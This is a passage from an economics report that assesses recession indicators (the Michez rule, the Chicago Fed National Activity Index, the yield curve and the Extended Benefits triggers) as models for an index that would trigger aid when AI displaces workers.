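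This is a useful warning for designers of an AI index, who will be under pressure to promise early signals. But the evidence for it is weaker than the ranking suggests. On the recessions alone, the earliness methods ranked in the middle. They fell to the bottom because of one other event, in which the worst of them scored 23 out of a possible 24. Choosing a selection method from seven tests is itself fitting the past, and the best method's lead over the second (3.71 to 3.83) is small.

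A cautious classifier can warn too late. If Michaillat had kept the classifier chosen in 1978, which has widely separated thresholds, the probability during the slowdown would have peaked at 42%. But its final warnings would have come an average of 7.8 months into a recession, later than the NBER's announcements.

The revised procedure discarded 493 classifiers because they reacted when the labor market weakened outside a recession. An index of AI displacement might need to react to that kind of weakening, so whether a rule counts as overfitted depends on the event the designer wants to detect.

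### What a perfect record can prove

The Michez rule detected all nine recessions between 1960 and 2022. If its long-run miss rate is *m*, the chance of nine detections in a row is (1 − *m*)⁹. With a miss rate of 28%, this is 0.72⁹, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, a perfect record over nine recessions therefore rules out only miss rates above 28%.

| Recessions, all detected | Highest miss rate compatible with the record |
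|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |

The US has had 15 recessions in 97 years. At that pace, it would take about 380 years to observe the 59 recessions needed to show that a rule misses no more than one in 20.

Even these limits are too optimistic for the Michez rule, because the calculation assumes the rule was fixed before the nine recessions happened. Michaillat and Saez chose the thresholds after seeing all nine. The six recessions in Michaillat's simulation are a fairer test, but detecting six out of six is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 39%. The calculation also assumes that recessions are independent of each other and that the economy doesn't change.

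The share of final warnings that are false is no easier to estimate. The simulation gave seven final warnings, one of them false. By the same kind of calculation, that result is compatible with a long-run share as high as 52%.

With no past episodes of AI displacement, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1 for every value of *m*, so the record does not rule out any miss rate.

### A test on Japan

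Pooling data from several countries would provide more recessions to test against, if a rule that works in one country also works in others. Sikand and Zhang (2026) tested US rules on Japan, which has had 11 official recessions since 1970, in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*. The Sahm rule, with its US threshold, detected four of them. Unemployment moves much less in Japan than in the US, so a rise of half a percentage point is rare even in a recession. Vacancies move more, and the Michez rule with a threshold of 0.29 tracked the recessions more closely.

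Sikand and Zhang then refitted everything to Japanese data, using Michaillat's 2025 method. They found 1.8 million classifiers with the right number of signals and selected six, which detected all 11 recessions an average of 0.06 months after they began. Among the others that the method counted as perfect, one gave its signals more than 17 years early on average. This was possible because the method counted signals without checking that each one matched the right recession. Michaillat's October 2026 version corrects this by adding limits on timing.

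Their out-of-sample tests show how quickly performance can decline when there are fewer events to learn from:

| Data used to choose the rules | Recessions in those data | Later recessions | Average delay (months) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2014 | 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| To 2004 | 8 | 3 | −3.9 | 1 |
| To 1994 | 6 | 5 | 23.1 | 2 |

The rules detected all the later recessions, but a signal that arrives almost two years late is useless for releasing aid. The good result in the first row is based on a single recession.

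Sikand and Zhang conclude that the approach works across countries. Their results support this for the general method of combining unemployment with vacancies, but they had to refit the thresholds to local recessions. The fit was also sensitive to individual recessions. When they left out the 2012 recession, which followed an earthquake and may have been unusual, the average delay rose from 0.06 months to about two months, and the estimated probability of a recession in 2025 fell from nearly 100% to around 80%.

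## The Chicago Fed National Activity Index: 85 series in one number

The Chicago Fed National Activity Index combines 85 monthly series into one number that shows whether the US economy is growing faster or slower than its long-run average. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has published it since March 2001. Its design comes from the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, who had built a similar index to forecast inflation. The index is a weighted average of the 85 series, with weights derived from the data. The Michez rule takes the smaller reading of its two series, but taking the smallest of 85 would almost never give a signal, because at least one series is nearly always doing well.

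### From raw series to index

A background paper from the Chicago Fed (2026) sorts the series into four categories: production and income (23 series); employment, unemployment and hours (24); personal consumption and housing (15); and sales, orders and inventories (23).

The first step removes trends, for example by converting employment and industrial production to monthly growth rates. The second step puts every series on a common scale by subtracting its historical average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of −1 in any series then means one standard deviation below its historical average.

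The weights come from the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures most of the series' shared movement. If *X* is a table with one row per month and one column per series, the weights are the eigenvector of *X*′*X* with the largest eigenvalue. Series that usually move with the others get larger weights than series that move independently. The Chicago Fed rescales the weighted sum to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so zero means growth at the historical trend.

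Take an invented index with three series: industrial production, payroll employment, and entry-level hiring in occupations with high AI exposure. Production and payrolls have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and hiring has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them. By symmetry, production and payrolls get the same weight. Call it 1, and call the weight on hiring *k*. The eigenvector must satisfy two equations, where λ is the eigenvalue:

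1.8 + 0.2*k* = λ

0.4 + *k* = λ*k*

The solution with the larger eigenvalue is *k* = √6 − 2, or about 0.45. Rescaled to a standard deviation of one, the index is:

Index = 0.49 × production + 0.49 × payrolls + 0.22 × hiring

In a month when production is 0.5 standard deviations above normal, payrolls are 0.4 below and hiring is 1 below, the index is 0.245 − 0.196 − 0.22 = −0.17, slightly below trend.

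The monthly index is volatile, so the Chicago Fed also publishes its three-month average, which has a recession threshold of −0.70. A third version, the diffusion index, measures how widespread the weakness is. For each month, it takes the total weight of the series that contributed positively and subtracts the total weight of the rest, with all weights scaled to sum to one. It then averages the results over three months. In the example, only production was positive, so the month's value before averaging is 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18.

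### Where −0.70 came from

*The 2001 recession and the Chicago Fed National Activity Index* (Evans, Liu and Pham-Kanter, 2002) set the threshold using the five recessions between 1967 and 2000. The index's three-month average had fallen below −0.70 six times after periods of expansion. Five of those falls signaled a recession within its first three months. The sixth, in July 1989, was a false alarm that followed a period of high interest rates. A threshold of −1.50 would have avoided the false alarm, but would not have identified the 1970 recession until its last month.

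Because the real data included only five recessions, the researchers also simulated about 2,000 years of the economy with a model fitted to that data. The simulation produced 404 recessions. A trigger level of −0.70 gave 394 recession signals, of which 285 were correct.

| Threshold | Index: calls that are correct | Index: recessions missed | Industrial production alone: calls that are correct | Industrial production alone: recessions missed |
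|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | 72% | 29% | 51% | 23% |
| −1.00 | 85% | 29% | 70% | 29% |
| −1.50 | 95% | 45% | 89% | 57% |

In the simulation, industrial production with a threshold of −1.00 does about as well as the full index at −0.70. The index is clearly better only when both thresholds are set to keep false alarms low. In the historical record, Evans and colleagues saw little difference between the index and a single good series. They still consider the other series worthwhile, comparing them to insurance on a house that has not burned down.

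A hypothetical indicator with no noise from individual series would have been right 74% of the time at −0.70, barely better than the index. Adding more series could therefore hardly improve the index. The remaining errors arise because mild recessions and weak expansions look alike.

Simulation provides more recessions to test against than the short record does, but all 404 simulated ones follow a pattern estimated from five actual recessions. To simulate AI displacement, a designer would have to assume how it affects each series, and the error rates would depend on those assumptions.

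### A fixed threshold on a moving scale

The Chicago Fed's current history of the index covers eight recessions. The table shows how many months after the peak in economic activity each signal came, with negative numbers for signals before the peak.

| Peak | Three-month average below −0.70 | Three-month average below −0.40 | Diffusion index below −0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
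| November 1973 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| January 1980 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| July 1981 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| July 1990 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| March 2001 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| December 2007 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| February 2020 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3.8** | **2.1** | **2.0** |

The −0.40 threshold comes from a method by Travis Berge and Òscar Jordà that treats misclassifying a recession month as just as bad as misclassifying an expansion month. With a threshold of −0.70, the index has been somewhat slower to signal a recession than the Sahm rule, which needs only the unemployment rate.

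The delays at −0.70 are also longer than they used to be. In the 2002 version of the history, the index crossed the threshold in the third month of the 1973–75 recession. In the current version, it crosses in October 1974, 11 months after the peak. As late as 2010, Brave and Butters reported in *Chicago Fed National Activity Index Turns Ten* that the index's signals since 1967 had come within one to three months of the official dates.

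Data revisions and replaced series may explain some of this change, but the pandemic probably explains more. FXEmpire's *United States Chicago Fed National Activity Index* (2025) lists a record low of −17.79 in April 2020. If an index has a standard deviation of one over 699 months, its squared deviations add up to about 699, and that month alone accounts for 316 of the total, or 45%. Rescaling the history to include it would shrink every other reading by about a quarter, so a downturn reading of −0.95 would become about −0.70. Since 2020 the Chicago Fed has trimmed such outliers when it estimates the weights, but it still applies those weights to untrimmed data.

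A law could therefore keep the −0.70 threshold and still end up with a stricter trigger than lawmakers intended. To prevent that, the law would also have to fix the averages and standard deviations.

### The record in real time

The first release, on March 5, 2001, raised the possibility of a recession almost nine months before the NBER committee announced one. The release of March 24, 2008 put the start of the next recession at December 2007, which the committee confirmed in December 2008. That release came more than a month before the April 2008 unemployment figures that would have triggered the Sahm rule. Brave and Butters count one false alarm between the two releases, in the second quarter of 2003.

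The index also avoided the false alarm of 2024. Moeller reports in *Chicago Fed National Activity Index Declines Again in October* that the three-month average was −0.24 that October, a few months after the Sahm and Michez rules had given their signals. In its January 2026 release, however, the Chicago Fed put the diffusion index at −0.43 for October 2025, below the −0.35 threshold, and no recession followed. Revisions later lowered that reading to −0.56 and that month's three-month average to −0.39, just above the more sensitive −0.40 threshold. October 2025 was unusual because the government shutdown had closed the statistical agencies and made the Chicago Fed cancel two releases.

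Choosing a level that signals the end of a recession has been harder. Evans and colleagues used a rise above +0.20. After the 1990–91 recession, the index didn't reach that level until November 1993, so aid tied to it would have continued for 32 months into the recovery. The Chicago Fed now considers a return above −0.70 more reliable, but in 2001 that happened in July, so aid would have stopped four months before the recession ended.

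### Revisions and the latest readings

When the Chicago Fed first publishes a month's index, about a third of the series are not yet available, so it projects them. Later releases replace the projections and include revisions to the other data.

| Month | First reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | −1.28 | −1.78 |
| October 2025 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| November 2025 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
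| February 2026 | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| April 2026 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| May 2026 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| June 2026 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

The six recent revisions average slightly less than 0.1. That is small compared with the distance from zero to −0.70, but it was enough to change February's sign (Haver Analytics, *Chicago Fed National Activity Index Slipped in March*, 2026). Revisions can also reverse direction. The Chicago Fed first put April at +0.14 and then raised it to +0.19. *Chicago Fed National Activity Index Up in June but Still Negative* (Haver Analytics, 2026) shows a later cut to +0.05.

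The largest revision in the table came during a recession, when a trigger would matter most. The Chicago Fed's *U.S. Recession Deepens in October* (2001) lowered September's index by 0.50, but the three-month average by only 0.11, from −0.95 to −1.06. An index averaged over months and series is somewhat better protected against revisions than a single series. Payrolls were revised by an average of 53,000 jobs between the first and third releases in 2025, according to Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). That is more than the average monthly gain in the year to September 2026.

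The three-month average fell from 0.03 in September 2026 to −0.05 in October, according to TrendForce's *United States* (2026), an automated summary of Chicago Fed data. The October value indicates that the economy was growing at very close to its trend rate.

### Weights that favor the business cycle

The 85 series have the business cycle in common. Evans and colleagues tested a version with 166 series, adding inflation rates, interest rates, money, commodity prices and share prices. It was almost identical to the original. That stability is useful in a recession index, but it also means adding a dozen series about AI would not turn the index into a measure of AI displacement.

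In the three-series example, if entry-level hiring falls 3 standard deviations below normal while production and payrolls stay at their averages, the index is 0.22 × −3 = −0.66, which does not reach the −0.70 trigger. If hiring were uncorrelated with the other two series, its weight would be zero, and the index would not change however far hiring fell. The method therefore gives the least weight to the series that would be most useful for distinguishing AI displacement from a recession.

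With 85 series, a shock to a few occupations would have even less effect. The employment series that Evans and colleagues list are broken down by industry and demographic group, not by occupation. The diffusion index would be even less sensitive, because a very large fall in one series counts the same as a small fall.

The Chicago Fed re-estimates the weights every month, so a lasting change in how the series move together would eventually affect them. But the data go back to 1967, so a few years of AI displacement would be a small part of the sample.

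### Output up, employment down

An index of overall activity can also hide displacement when strong production offsets weak employment. In November 2025, when the unemployment rate was 4.6%, employment-related series contributed −0.07 to the index and production-related series contributed +0.08. The index was −0.04.

Contributions this small are weak evidence on their own, but AI could produce much larger ones. Suppose it lowered the employment contribution to −0.60, more than four times the recent low of −0.13 that Haver Analytics' *Chicago Fed National Activity Index Negative in July After June's Upwardly Revised* (2026) reports for February 2026. If higher productivity raised the production contribution to +0.35, close to its February 2025 level, and the other two categories stayed at zero, the index would be −0.25, about the same as its September 2024 reading of −0.27. Moeller finds a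 91% correlation over 20 years between the three-month average and quarterly economic growth, so an AI boom in output would tend to raise the index regardless of what happened to jobs.

This offsetting suits a recession index because a recession is a fall in activity across the economy. According to the background paper, the weights become critical when the series point in different directions. An AI index would have to work under those conditions.

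GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, and Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) noted a continuing gap between output and the labor-market indicators. AI is one possible reason, but unemployment has also been falling, and Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, expects it to keep falling into 2027 while job growth stays low. The employment category compares job growth with its average since 1967, a period when the labor force usually grew faster than it does now. The category can therefore look weak even when few people are having trouble finding work.

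### Alternatives for an AI index

The simplest remedy is to report the categories separately, as the Chicago Fed already does, and give employment its own threshold. Evans and colleagues tried the employment category alone as a recession indicator. It avoided the false alarm of July 1989 but did not detect the 1973–75 recession until late 1974.

An index of the difference between production and employment could pick out months when production is strong and employment is weak, but it would tend to give a false alarm after each recession. Production turns positive soon after a recession ends, while employment makes its largest negative contribution near the end of the recession and takes longer to improve. A designer could ignore signals in the first two years of an expansion, as the Chicago Fed does when it uses the activity index to warn of inflation. But if Briggs is right that AI displacement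 will be concentrated in recessions, the new index would then give no warning while many of the job losses were still showing up.

Another option is to build the index from exposure gaps, which private payroll records now make it possible to measure. Let *C* be the effect of the business cycle on employment growth and *A* the effect of AI, and suppose AI affects only the exposed occupations:

Growth in exposed occupations = *b*₁*C* + *A* + noise

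Growth in other occupations = *b*₂*C* + noise

Exposure gap = (*b*₁ − *b*₂)*C* + *A* + noise

If the cycle affects both groups equally, it drops out of the gap. If *b*₁ is 1.2 and *b*₂ is 1, a slump that cuts employment growth by 3 points in other occupations produces a gap of −0.6 points even if AI has no effect. The gap is also noisier than either series if their random errors are independent. Combining gaps in employment, openings and hours would reduce the noise, but the first principal component would then capture whatever those gaps had in common, which could be the effect of interest rates if the exposed jobs were mostly in technology and finance.

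The weights could also come from a different rule. In *Nowcasting Using the Chicago Fed National Activity Index*, Brave and Butters (2014) built an alternative version that predicted current GDP growth better and followed recessions more closely, so the original weights are not the best possible even for their own purpose. But they could judge the improvement only because they had GDP figures and recession dates to compare the two versions against, and there is no such target for AI displacement.

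Equal weights need no target. In the three-series example, each weight would be 0.43, and the 3-point fall in hiring would take the index to −1.29, well past −0.70. A random fluctuation in hiring would also have about twice its previous effect. A category's influence would depend on how many series the designer puts in it, so equal weights are not neutral. With the Chicago Fed's list, employment would get 24/85, or 28%, of the total weight.

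A designer could instead keep the principal component as a measure of the business cycle and subtract its effect from each labor-market series. In the example, hiring correlates at about 0.42 with the index. When the index is at −0.66, the cycle would account for 0.42 × −0.66 = −0.28 of the fall in hiring, leaving −2.72 unexplained. The index is well suited to this use, but the subtraction would also remove any AI displacement that usually coincided with recessions.

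## The yield curve: a signal that comes before the event

The yield curve has usually signalled a recession many months before it starts, while the Sahm rule, the Michez rule and the Chicago Fed's index mostly detect recessions that have already started. The curve is a graph of the interest rates on US government debt, from bills that mature in a few weeks to 30-year bonds. Lenders normally want a higher rate for lending for longer, so the curve slopes upward. Economists measure the slope by the term spread, which is a long-term rate minus a short-term one. When short rates rise above long rates, the spread turns negative and the curve is inverted. Unlike jobs data, Treasury rates are available every day and are not revised.

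### Why inversions have come before recessions

A ten-year rate roughly equals the average short-term rate that investors expect over the next ten years, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for holding a long bond. An inversion therefore usually means that investors expect short-term rates to fall. Estrella and Trubin describe the typical sequence in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*. The Federal Reserve raises short-term rates to bring down inflation, and long-term rates rise less because investors expect the Fed to reverse course once inflation eases. Meanwhile, higher borrowing costs slow the economy. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (2018) adds that banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term rates, so a flat curve makes new loans less profitable and may reduce lending.

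Engstrom and Sharpe (2018), in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve*, call the link between the yield curve and recessions a case of "reverse causality". In their account, investors who already fear a recession expect the Fed to cut rates, and that expectation lowers longer-term rates. The curve can still warn of an ordinary recession without causing it, provided that investors are usually right. But if Engstrom and Sharpe are correct, the curve would signal AI job loss only if investors foresaw it and expected the Fed to cut rates in response.

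### From a spread to a probability

The New York Fed turns the spread into a recession probability with a type of model that Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin developed in the 1990s:

Probability of being in a recession 12 months from now = F(α + β × spread)

The spread is the monthly average of the ten-year Treasury rate minus the three-month rate. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Estrella and Trubin fitted the two constants to data from 1959 to 2005 and got α = −0.6045 and β = −0.7374.

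In July 2006 the spread was 0.01 percentage points, which made the sum in brackets −0.612. F(−0.612) is 27%, so the estimated probability that the US would be in a recession in July 2007 was 27%. The US was not in a recession that month, but one began six months later.

The model uses the level of the spread, whereas the Sahm rule uses a change in unemployment. The spread has a natural threshold at zero. The San Francisco Fed, using the one-year rate as its short rate, found that a threshold very close to zero gave the best trade-off between false alarms and misses. Monthly averages are safer than daily figures, since between 1968 and 2005 the spread was negative on 100 days in months when its average was not.

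The table shows the formula's result for the lowest monthly spread in the year before each recession, as Estrella and Trubin report it, and for the spread in August 2024.

| Recession began | Months with a negative spread in the year before | Lowest spread | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | 10 | −0.51 | 41% |
| December 1973 | 6 | −1.59 | 71% |
| February 1980 | 12 | −2.20 | 85% |
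| August 1981 | 10 | −3.51 | 98% |
| August 1990 | 3 | −0.08 | 29% |
| April 2001 | 7 | −0.70 | 46% |
| None (August 2024) | – | −1.32 | 64% |

A threshold high enough to exclude the 2024 reading would have missed three of the six recessions.

### The record, and the inversion of 2022–2024

Lead times depend on which interest rates the spread compares. *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), a note from the Canadian bank BMO, finds that the ten-year/three-month spread turned negative between 6 and 17 months before each of the seven recessions from 1969 to 2007, with an average of 12 months. For the ten-year/two-year spread, the range was 11 to 23 months. The San Francisco Fed's version, which goes back to 1955, has a range of 6 to 24 months.

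The errors also depend on the choice of rates. The San Francisco Fed's spread signaled all nine recessions from 1955 on, with one false alarm in the mid-1960s. The three-month version had the same false alarm but missed the recessions of 1957 and 1960. The two-year version gave a false alarm in June 1998, when it averaged −0.02 for a single month.

The ten-year/two-year spread inverted in July 2022 and stayed negative for about 26 months. The ten-year/three-month spread inverted in November 2022, so based on past lead times, a recession should have started by April 2024. But in late September 2024 that spread was still −0.82 percentage points, and GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.0% in the second quarter. Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) reports an unofficial model that uses recent movements in the three-month rate as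 well as the spread. The model put the probability of a recession starting within a year at 83% in late 2023 and still at 75% in April 2025, but no recession followed.

BMO blames lasting changes that flatten the curve. Fed officials' median estimate of the normal short-term rate fell from 4.25% in 2012 to 2.875% in 2024, the Fed's inflation target made investors less worried about future inflation, and its bond purchases held down long-term rates. All three would make inversions, but not recessions, more common.

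This explanation is plausible, but economists had already considered similar ones. In 2018, the San Francisco Fed tested whether low interest rates or a low term premium weakened the signal and found that they did not. *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions* (Wright, February 2006) attributed a flat curve to low term premiums and concluded that it did not seem to signal a sharp slowdown. This was correct for the next four quarters, but the deepest recession in decades began less than two years later.

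Expected disinflation is a better explanation, partly because it came before the inversion. In March 2022, Engstrom and Sharpe noted in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve, Reprise* that bond prices implied inflation of about 4.5% a year over the next two years but only 3% over the next ten. That gap alone raises two-year rates relative to ten-year rates. They added that investors might later expect the Fed to stop tightening just because inflation had eased. The San Francisco Fed's sample covers nine recessions but includes few cases where inflation fell quickly without a downturn, so a model fitted to it would tend to predict a recession in such a case.

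A post on the economics website Econlib suggests that government stimulus and the AI boom raised the natural rate of interest, the level above which the Fed's rate slows the economy. Another post there, *Lessons from a non recession* (2024), argues that no recession signal can stay reliable, because the Fed would act on it and prevent the recession. A trigger for job-loss aid would be less exposed to this problem, because paying displaced workers does not stop the displacement.

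The yield curve inverted in 2019 and a recession followed in 2020, but the pandemic caused the recession, so it is unclear whether the inversion should count as a correct signal. BMO leaves the episode out, while Engstrom and Sharpe warn that statistical models will wrongly count it as a success for the yield curve.

### Wright's model and the near-term spread

Wright tried to reduce false alarms by adding the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Fed controls. With the spread alone, his model had given nearly even odds of a recession in 1995 and 1998, and none followed. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, gives the version that a website updated weekly from 2006 to 2008:

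Probability of a recession within four quarters = F(−2.17 − 0.76 × spread + 0.35 × federal funds rate)

The probability peaked at 50% on April 4, 2007, nine months before the recession began, then declined steadily. Michaillat, citing the published version of Hamilton's paper, puts it at 0.1% on August 20, 2008, eight months into the recession and just before its worst phase. The 2010 draft gives 10%, but the formula supports the lower figure. By August 2008 the Fed had cut its rate to 2% and the spread was back to about 2 points, so the probability is F(−2.17 − 1.52 + 0.70) = F(−2.99), or 0.1%.

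In the model, the Fed's response to the downturn had counted as a good sign. BMO's dates show the same pattern in the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008. The three-month spread turned positive again two to seven months before each recession began. A law that paid aid only while the curve was inverted would have stopped payments before most of the layoffs.

Engstrom and Sharpe locate the useful information at the short end of the curve. Their near-term forward spread is the three-month rate that investors expect six quarters from now, minus today's three-month rate. They calculate the expected rate from two Treasury yields:

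Forward rate = 7 × (seven-quarter yield) − 6 × (six-quarter yield)

If the seven-quarter yield is 4.0% and the six-quarter yield is 4.1%, the forward rate for the seventh quarter is (7 × 4.0) − (6 × 4.1) = 3.4%. With today's three-month rate at 4.5%, the near-term spread is −1.1 percentage points, so investors expect substantial rate cuts. Ten-year rates reflect the same expectations, but they also move with term premiums and beliefs about the distant future, which have little bearing on next year's economy.

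In data from 1972 to 2018, a typical fall in the near-term spread, about 0.8 percentage points, raised the estimated probability of a recession by 35 percentage points. A typical fall in the ten-year/two-year spread raised it by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that the near-term spread predicts better than the ten-year/three-month spread, which the New York Fed uses, was weaker because those two measures overlap.

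The near-term spread's advantage over the long spread looks small on later data. A Federal Reserve (2019) note scored several models by how well they ranked periods with a recession in the next 12 months above other periods, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Out of sample, the long spread scored 0.70 and the near-term spread 0.73, with overlapping margins of error. The excess bond premium, which is the extra return investors demand on corporate bonds beyond the expected cost of defaults, scored 0.78, and combining it with either spread gave 0.88. In *Financial Market Perceptions of Recession Risk*, King, Levin and Perli (2007) also found far fewer false alarms when they added corporate credit spreads to the yield curve.

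### What a warning with uncertain timing is good for

Leaving out 2019, the three-month spread has inverted nine times since 1957, and a recession followed seven of those inversions. By the calculation used earlier for the Michez rule, this record is compatible with a long-run share of false alarms as high as 55%. When the spread first reaches zero, the New York Fed formula gives only a 27% chance of being in a recession exactly 12 months later. Much of the gap between that figure and the seven-in-nine record comes from not knowing when the recession will start.

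States can prepare despite that uncertainty, because most of the work remains useful if the recession comes a year late. They can upgrade the computers that process benefit claims, train temporary staff, build up their unemployment insurance funds or arrange places on training courses. Legislatures can decide in advance who would qualify for aid and how much they would get. These measures need months of notice, which the Sahm rule doesn't provide.

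Payments have to be timed to the recession, so a coincident indicator with a known delay of three months is a more useful trigger for them than one that leads by anywhere from 6 to 24 months. Extra weeks of benefits help only people who are already out of work, and a check sent 20 months before a recession will mostly have been spent by the time it starts.

Hamilton describes a forecasting project that supports this division. Stock and Watson, whose work the Chicago Fed's index is based on, began publishing monthly recession probabilities in 1988. Their leading index, which relied partly on an interest-rate spread that had jumped before every recession in their sample, gave no warning of the 1990 recession. But in July 2001, their coincident index put the probability that the economy had been in recession in May at 76%, and the economy was in fact in recession that month.

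### Interest rates as a signal of AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief should push rates up. In the simplest version of the theory:

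Real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk and γ = 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, implies 31%. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either such AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

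The paper finds that higher interest rates go with higher later growth, both in data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and in forecasts covering 89 countries. It does not test whether rates are linked to later employment, and employment does not appear in the formula. If AI eliminated a million jobs but total growth stayed at 2%, the predicted interest rate would not change.

It is unclear whether expected displacement should raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over labor income and to benefit people in proportion to their wealth. In the model, households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

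News about AI has had the opposite effect on actual bond prices. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Their later paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), extended the sample to 30 releases through December 2025 and again found that yields fell, especially around releases that forecasters read as signs of faster AI progress.

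The 2025 paper's model implies that investors lowered their growth expectations or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether lower growth expectations fully explain the reaction. Andrews and Farboodi also note that AI companies could profit from replacing workers without much effect on growth, which would be consistent with falling yields and rising share prices. But the evidence from the releases covers only how investors reacted, not whether employment later fell. An index designer could not yet say which direction of movement should count as a warning.

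### Share prices, forecasts and measures of AI itself

Share prices have a similar problem. Chow and colleagues show that even rapid growth could lower them, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. If a firm's workers are highly exposed to AI, their jobs could be at risk whether its share price rises or falls. A rise could mean that investors expect a smaller wage bill, while a fall could mean that they expect AI rivals to take the firm's customers. Andrews and Farboodi cite a small literature that uses job postings or asset prices to study AI's effects on workers and firms. An index would need more specific estimates from such work of how much employment falls after a price movement of a given size, and how much later.

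Employment forecasts are at least about the right quantity, and anyone can check them against later figures, but their record at turning points is not encouraging. Professional forecasters have been worse at predicting recessions a few quarters ahead than a simple model based on the yield spread. They also did not expect the fall in payrolls in November 2026, even after the month had ended. Long-range forecasts of AI displacement, such as Briggs's, cover a whole transition, so most of the outcomes needed to score them have not happened yet.

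Measures of AI capability should rise before displacement does, since a system must be able to do a task before an employer can replace someone with it. The lag could range from months to decades, depending on cost, regulation and how firms reorganize work. If displacement is concentrated in recessions, as Briggs expects, AI could cross a capability threshold years before the jobs disappear. Adoption measures change closer to the time of job losses, but a firm that adopts AI may cut staff, keep the same staff and produce more, or expand.

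AI exposure scores are the easiest of these measures to test against later employment, because researchers can use payroll records to track the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations. That can show whether the scores identify the jobs at risk. It cannot establish a lead time, as seven recessions did for the yield curve, because the scores do not indicate when those jobs might be lost. Until there is evidence on timing, a capability or adoption threshold would be better suited to starting preparations than to releasing payments.

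## Extended unemployment benefits: triggers written into US law

The Extended Benefits program has a trigger, unlike the indicators described so far. Congress created the program in 1970 to give people extra weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment in their state crosses thresholds written into the law.

Regular unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states and usually replaces half of a worker's previous wage, up to a maximum. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) puts the average payment at $475 a week in the year to February 2026. When a state meets the conditions for Extended Benefits, people who have used up their regular benefits can get 13 or 20 more weeks at the same rate. The federal government and the state each pay half the cost.

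### The thresholds

The law uses two measures of unemployment. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of workers in insured jobs, averaged over 13 weeks. The total unemployment rate is the state's ordinary unemployment rate, averaged over three months.

| Trigger | Level | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
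| Mandatory for every state | Insured rate of at least 5% | At least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of at least 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of at least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Part of the same option | Total rate of at least 8% | Same as above | 20 |

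Weeks of benefits from different triggers are not added together, so the maximum is 20. In 1992, Congress added the optional trigger based on the total unemployment rate. According to the Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), the trigger based on the insured unemployment rate had failed to activate benefits in many states during the recession of the early 1990s.

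Payments begin in the third week after a state meets the conditions. Once the program switches on or off in a state, it must stay that way for at least 13 weeks, under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods* (2025). This prevents the rapid switching that rounded data would cause in the Sahm rule. But when the program switches off, payments stop for everyone at once, even people who have collected only a few of the extra weeks.

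Rounding can also decide whether a state qualifies. Suppose a state's total rate is 9.2% and the lower of the two earlier rates is 8.4%, a ratio of 1.095. Until April 2011 the department dropped everything after the second decimal place, so the state would have been at 109% and received no extended benefits. The department now rounds to the nearest hundredth, which puts the state at 110% and gives its workers 20 extra weeks.

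### High but steady unemployment

The comparison with earlier years, known as the look-back, limits aid to states where unemployment is high and rising, so aid can end while unemployment is still high. In the example below, a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there. The state uses the total-rate option, and the table compares the same three months of each year.

| Year | Unemployment rate | Relative to one year earlier | Relative to two years earlier | Extra weeks |
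|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 9% | 180% | 180% | 20 |
| 3 | 9% | 100% | 180% | 20 |
| 4 | 9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

By year 4, both comparison years have the same high rate, so benefits stop even though work is no easier to find. Unemployment would have to reach 9.9% to restart them. In December 2010, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, which would continue benefits through year 4 but not year 5.

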